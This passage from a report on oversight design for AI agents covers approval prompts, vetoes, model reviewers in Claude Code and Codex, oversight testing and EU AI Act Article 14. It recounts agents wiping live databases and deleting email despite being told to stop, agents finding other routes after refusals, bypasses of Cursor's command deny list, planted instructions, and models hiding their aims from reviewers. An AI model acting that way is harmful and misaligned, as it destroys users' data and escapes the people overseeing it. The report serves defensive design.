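Longer prompts take more effort to read. In the same study, the best prompt raised participants' workload scores from 27 to 43 out of 100 compared with the ordinary prompt, and lowered approvals of legitimate requests from 92 to 86 per cent. It also took 17 seconds longer, which costs about $0.25 at the wage assumed earlier. It raised refusals of unsafe requests by 31 percentage points, so the extra time is worthwhile if the expected loss is more than about $0.80. The gain would probably be smaller in real work, where unsafe requests are rare. If it were only 3 points, the threshold would be about $8, still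 below the $10 in the example. These figures leave out the cost of refusing legitimate work, so the detailed prompt suits rare, serious actions better than routine ones.

A clear summary could be wrong, and people might trust it for the same reason that Patriot crews trusted the symbol on their screens. Hossain and colleagues therefore link each statement in a summary to the events that support it. They have not yet tested whether people notice when a summary is wrong.

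The approval must also apply only to the action shown on the screen. If another program changes the file or the recipient after the user agrees, the software should check again. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Code can refuse an action that another program altered after a model reviewed it.

### What to call it

Each command should have the same effect whatever state the system is in. White's F/A-18 was shot down after an order to ready the launchers, because in automatic mode readying them was enough to fire them. Designers can list what each command does in every mode, then split or rename any whose effect varies.

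In Claude Code, the effect of one keyboard shortcut depends on when the user presses it. In plan mode, the agent proposes changes without making them, and pressing Shift and Tab together normally leaves the mode. If the agent has just presented its plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who meant to back out could start the work by accident. The harm would usually be small, because the user can interrupt the agent and restore earlier versions of the files, but the same design would be dangerous for a payment or a deletion.

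Options that combine two decisions are a milder problem. One answer to a Claude Code prompt is "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which approves one command and hands later ones to the model reviewer. The label states both effects, but a hurried user may read only the first word. Codex had an option with a much less informative name, "full-auto". As *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) explains, it gave the agent write access to its working folder and turned off approval prompts. OpenAI has since removed it.

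Preparation should run without the access needed for the final step, because a good name alone does not make it safe. In the Supabase case, the agent was only planning a repair when its comparison tool wiped the live database. Without that access, a "prepare" command cannot carry out the final step even if someone misunderstands the command or the software has a fault.

Approvals need to be equally narrow. When a user approves a blocked action in conversation with Claude Code, the message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch of a project the agent may overwrite. The approval then covers one action unless the user says otherwise.

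Refusals can be ambiguous too, because agents look for another way when someone denies a request. A user who rejects one deletion command probably does not want a different command that deletes the same data. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when a model reviewer refuses an action, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome another way. The agent could ignore this instruction, so OpenAI's software also stops it after repeated refusals.

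Separate commands are slower for experienced users, who may want to approve a plan and start work with one key. A single key is reasonable when both effects are easy to undo, but if either is irreversible, separate commands are worth the extra second or two. These recommendations about wording are all inferences from the cases, since none of the experiments measured how often people misunderstand an agent's commands.

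### Confirmation or veto

A confirmation step still protects the user if they are away from the screen. A veto protects them only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect < time until the action is irreversible

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, so a veto would have been useless unless the action had been delayed. USS Gettysburg made its second launch 92 seconds after the first, and almost five minutes passed without an order to halt. Fast, irreversible actions therefore need confirmation, while a veto suits actions that are slow or easy to undo.

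Designers can make a veto practical by delaying the action. PocketOS's hosting company already applied a 48-hour delay to deletions made from its dashboard. PocketOS waited more than 30 hours for a useful answer from the company, so a one-hour delay would have been enough only if PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion itself.

Staged execution limits the damage done before a stop:

loss before the stop = speed of the action × time needed to stop it

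An agent that deletes 100 emails a minute will delete 300 if the user takes three minutes to stop it. If the software makes it wait for approval after every 20, a user who spots the problem in the first batch loses at most 20. But if the user wants to keep one email in 100 and the agent deletes them in random order, the first batch has only about an 18 per cent chance of containing one. Pausing for approval is therefore much better at exposing a plan that is wrong about most of the data than one that makes occasional errors.

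Backups keep a deletion reversible for longer. They need to be out of the agent's reach, because wiping PocketOS's volume also deleted the backups attached to it, and somebody needs to have practised restoring them. Backups cannot undo an agent's publishing a password or sending a confidential file, so those actions need a confirmation or a delay before anything leaves the organisation.

If nobody answers a confirmation request, the agent should by default not act. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the agent pause, and that the prompt state what will happen if the user does not respond. Codex and Claude Code also withhold the action when their model reviewer fails to reach a verdict. Codex also tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe.

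Inaction can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so the software should group changes into sets that either finish or get reversed. A harder case is an agent defending a network against an intruder who will steal data while the agent waits. This resembles a Patriot battery facing a ballistic missile, and the same reasoning can justify a veto rather than requiring confirmation. The agent's owner should decide in advance which actions may proceed without an answer, and choose ones that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a computer rather than erasing it.

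The stop control has to work without the agent's cooperation. Yue's messages did not stop OpenClaw from deleting her email, but ending its processes did. Ending the processes may not be enough for agents that use other companies' services, because a deletion already queued there can continue after the agent has stopped. A complete stop would also cancel the agent's credentials and any jobs it had submitted. This is also an inference from the cases.

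### How to divide the review

The easiest way to reduce approvals is to limit what the agent can reach. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within a sandbox, where they needed no approval. A model reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and asked the user about the other three. Asking people about all 720 would have cost $360 at $0.50 per prompt, compared with $1.50 for three.

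Claude Code and Codex combine sandboxes, fixed rules, model reviewers and human approval in different ways. The table follows Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's account of its reviewer and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews by default | A model, in terminal and VS Code sessions | The user, who can choose a model reviewer instead |
| What usually runs without review | Reading files and editing those in the project | Reading, editing and running commands inside the sandbox, with no network access |
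| What the model reviewer sees | The user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not their results | The user's messages, relevant actions and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning |
| If the reviewer gives no verdict | The action does not run | The action does not run |
| After repeated refusals | Claude Code asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Codex stops the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
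| How a user can override a refusal | By naming the specific action, though some refusals stand | By approving one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again |

Codex relies more on the sandbox, and Claude Code relies more on reviewing actions, although its users can add a sandbox. A sandbox protects everything outside it even if a reviewer makes a mistake, but an agent can do damage inside it without review. Codex reduces that risk by making the project's saved history read-only. An agent could still ruin work the user has not yet saved there.

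Codex's reviewer sees the results of earlier actions, so it can sometimes check the basis for a request, but those results may contain an attacker's instructions. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see the results, so it isn't exposed to instructions in them, but it has less information. Anthropic makes up for some of this by having the software run its own checks. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code looks for such work and passes the result to the reviewer.

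In OpenAI's tests, its reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of artificial examples in which an agent went too far, and 99.3 per cent of attempts to use planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. OpenAI was testing its own product on examples it had partly created, so the rates could be lower elsewhere. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or act entirely within the sandbox.

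Some actions should be impossible for the agent, whoever approves them. A limit that the user states in conversation is too weak for this. Claude Code's reviewer will enforce "don't push" (don't upload changes), but the limit can disappear when the software shortens the conversation, as Yue's instruction did. A deny rule stays in force, but it has gaps if it only matches the text of a command. Ou reports that people found four ways around a list of forbidden commands in the programming agent Cursor, including encoding the command or putting it in a script. Giving the agent credentials that don't permit the action is safer, because then the wording of the command doesn't matter.

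A user may occasionally need an action that the agent cannot perform. They can do it themselves, which takes longer but makes it clear who decided.

Asking users to write the rules has not worked well. In Yan's experiment, 35 participants each set four rules, one each for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and still ran. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered that went beyond the task, but a blanket "never" on spending would also have blocked the airport ride that the task required. A few narrow prohibitions, written by someone who understands the system, would avoid much of this problem.

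For unfamiliar actions, a middle course is to ask for approval only when the rules neither allow nor forbid the action. OpenAI handles network access for its own staff's agents this way. It allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for the rest.

Human review seems more useful for plans than for permission prompts, since Claude Code users reject plans far more often. A user can compare a plan with what they wanted. But approving a plan does not help if the agent then departs from it, and a sensible plan for PocketOS's routine task would not have mentioned deleting a volume. The software should treat an approved plan as a limit and stop the agent before any serious action outside it.

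People should also decide on irreversible steps and on cases where the software lacks evidence. Hossain and colleagues tested a program that tracked where data came from and blocked actions that broke the user's restriction. With one agent, the program cut runs in which something forbidden happened from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. When the program had incomplete records and blocked every uncertain case, the agent completed only 77 per cent of harmless tasks. The researchers suggest sending uncertain cases to a person with a statement of what is missing.

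### How to test the arrangement

An organisation can plant harmless imitations of dangerous requests to measure how often people catch them, as Anthropic did in its experiment. It should also record how many prompts each person had answered before seeing the imitation and how often they refuse ordinary requests.

About 100 planted requests early in sessions and another 100 late would usually be enough to distinguish a 17 per cent catch rate from a 5 per cent one. A team of 20 people who each receive one planted request a week would need ten weeks to get through all 200. Comparing the same people early and late would avoid the weakness in Anthropic's figures, which compare different testers.

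Planted requests add to staff's workload, and staff may resent them as traps. One planted request a week adds little work: for someone who answers 100 prompts a day over a five-day week, it would be one prompt in 500. Managers can tell staff beforehand that tests will happen, without saying when, and use the results to judge the prompts instead of the staff. Planting too many would make staff unusually alert and give a misleadingly high catch rate.

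Operators should also rehearse stopping the agent. A drill should begin without warning, sometimes at night, and run until the last job has stopped and somebody has restored the data from a backup. The slowest drills matter most, because if nine in ten end within four minutes and the tenth takes 20 minutes, a five-minute delay will be too short about one time in ten.

These tests would be most informative for the measures that nobody has yet tried in an experiment:

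| Measure | Evidence so far | A useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the exact action, the user's restriction and the history | Tested on volunteers, who approved fewer unsafe requests | Make unsafe requests rare |
| Stating the combined consequence | Tested, but the added benefit is uncertain | Include some incorrect summaries |
| Showing assumptions and failed checks | Inference from PocketOS, Replit and Gettysburg | Show them to half the reviewers |
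| One effect per command | Inference from the loss of White's F/A-18 | Ask users to predict what each command will do |
| Delays, staged execution and an outside stop | Inference from PocketOS, Gettysburg and OpenClaw | Timed drills |
| A model reviewer for routine actions | Tested, with catch rates that vary widely by type of case | Use difficult cases from the organisation's own work |
| Human review of plans | Only rejection rates are known | Plant a harmful step in a plan |

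### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, reports that member states gave final approval to a delay. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I. Both ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give these dates.

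The article covers only high-risk systems. A programming agent does not become high-risk merely by acting on its own, but an agent that selects job candidates could be. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not cover air defences.

*Article 14*, in the current wording reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system through a button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

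The article does not require a permission prompt for every action, so a provider could comply by combining limited access, model review and human decisions. It also sets no time limit for stopping the system. If an action becomes irreversible after nine seconds, a stop button that takes five minutes to halt it would give an overseer no real control, even if it left the system in a safe state. Stop drills would show whether the button works fast enough.

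Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since wrong advice misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had AI training. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, by focusing on providers, the law neglects the design and context that cause the bias. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but even a competent overseer can get too many prompts or too little information.

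*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes defining a clear standard for effective oversight as a continuing challenge. Regulators could measure the share of planted requests that overseers catch, though the acceptable share would depend on the harm at stake and on how much of it other safeguards prevent.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. The second check adds little if both reviewers look at the same blurred photograph beside the same suggested name, as with the two Patriot batteries that reported the same false missile.
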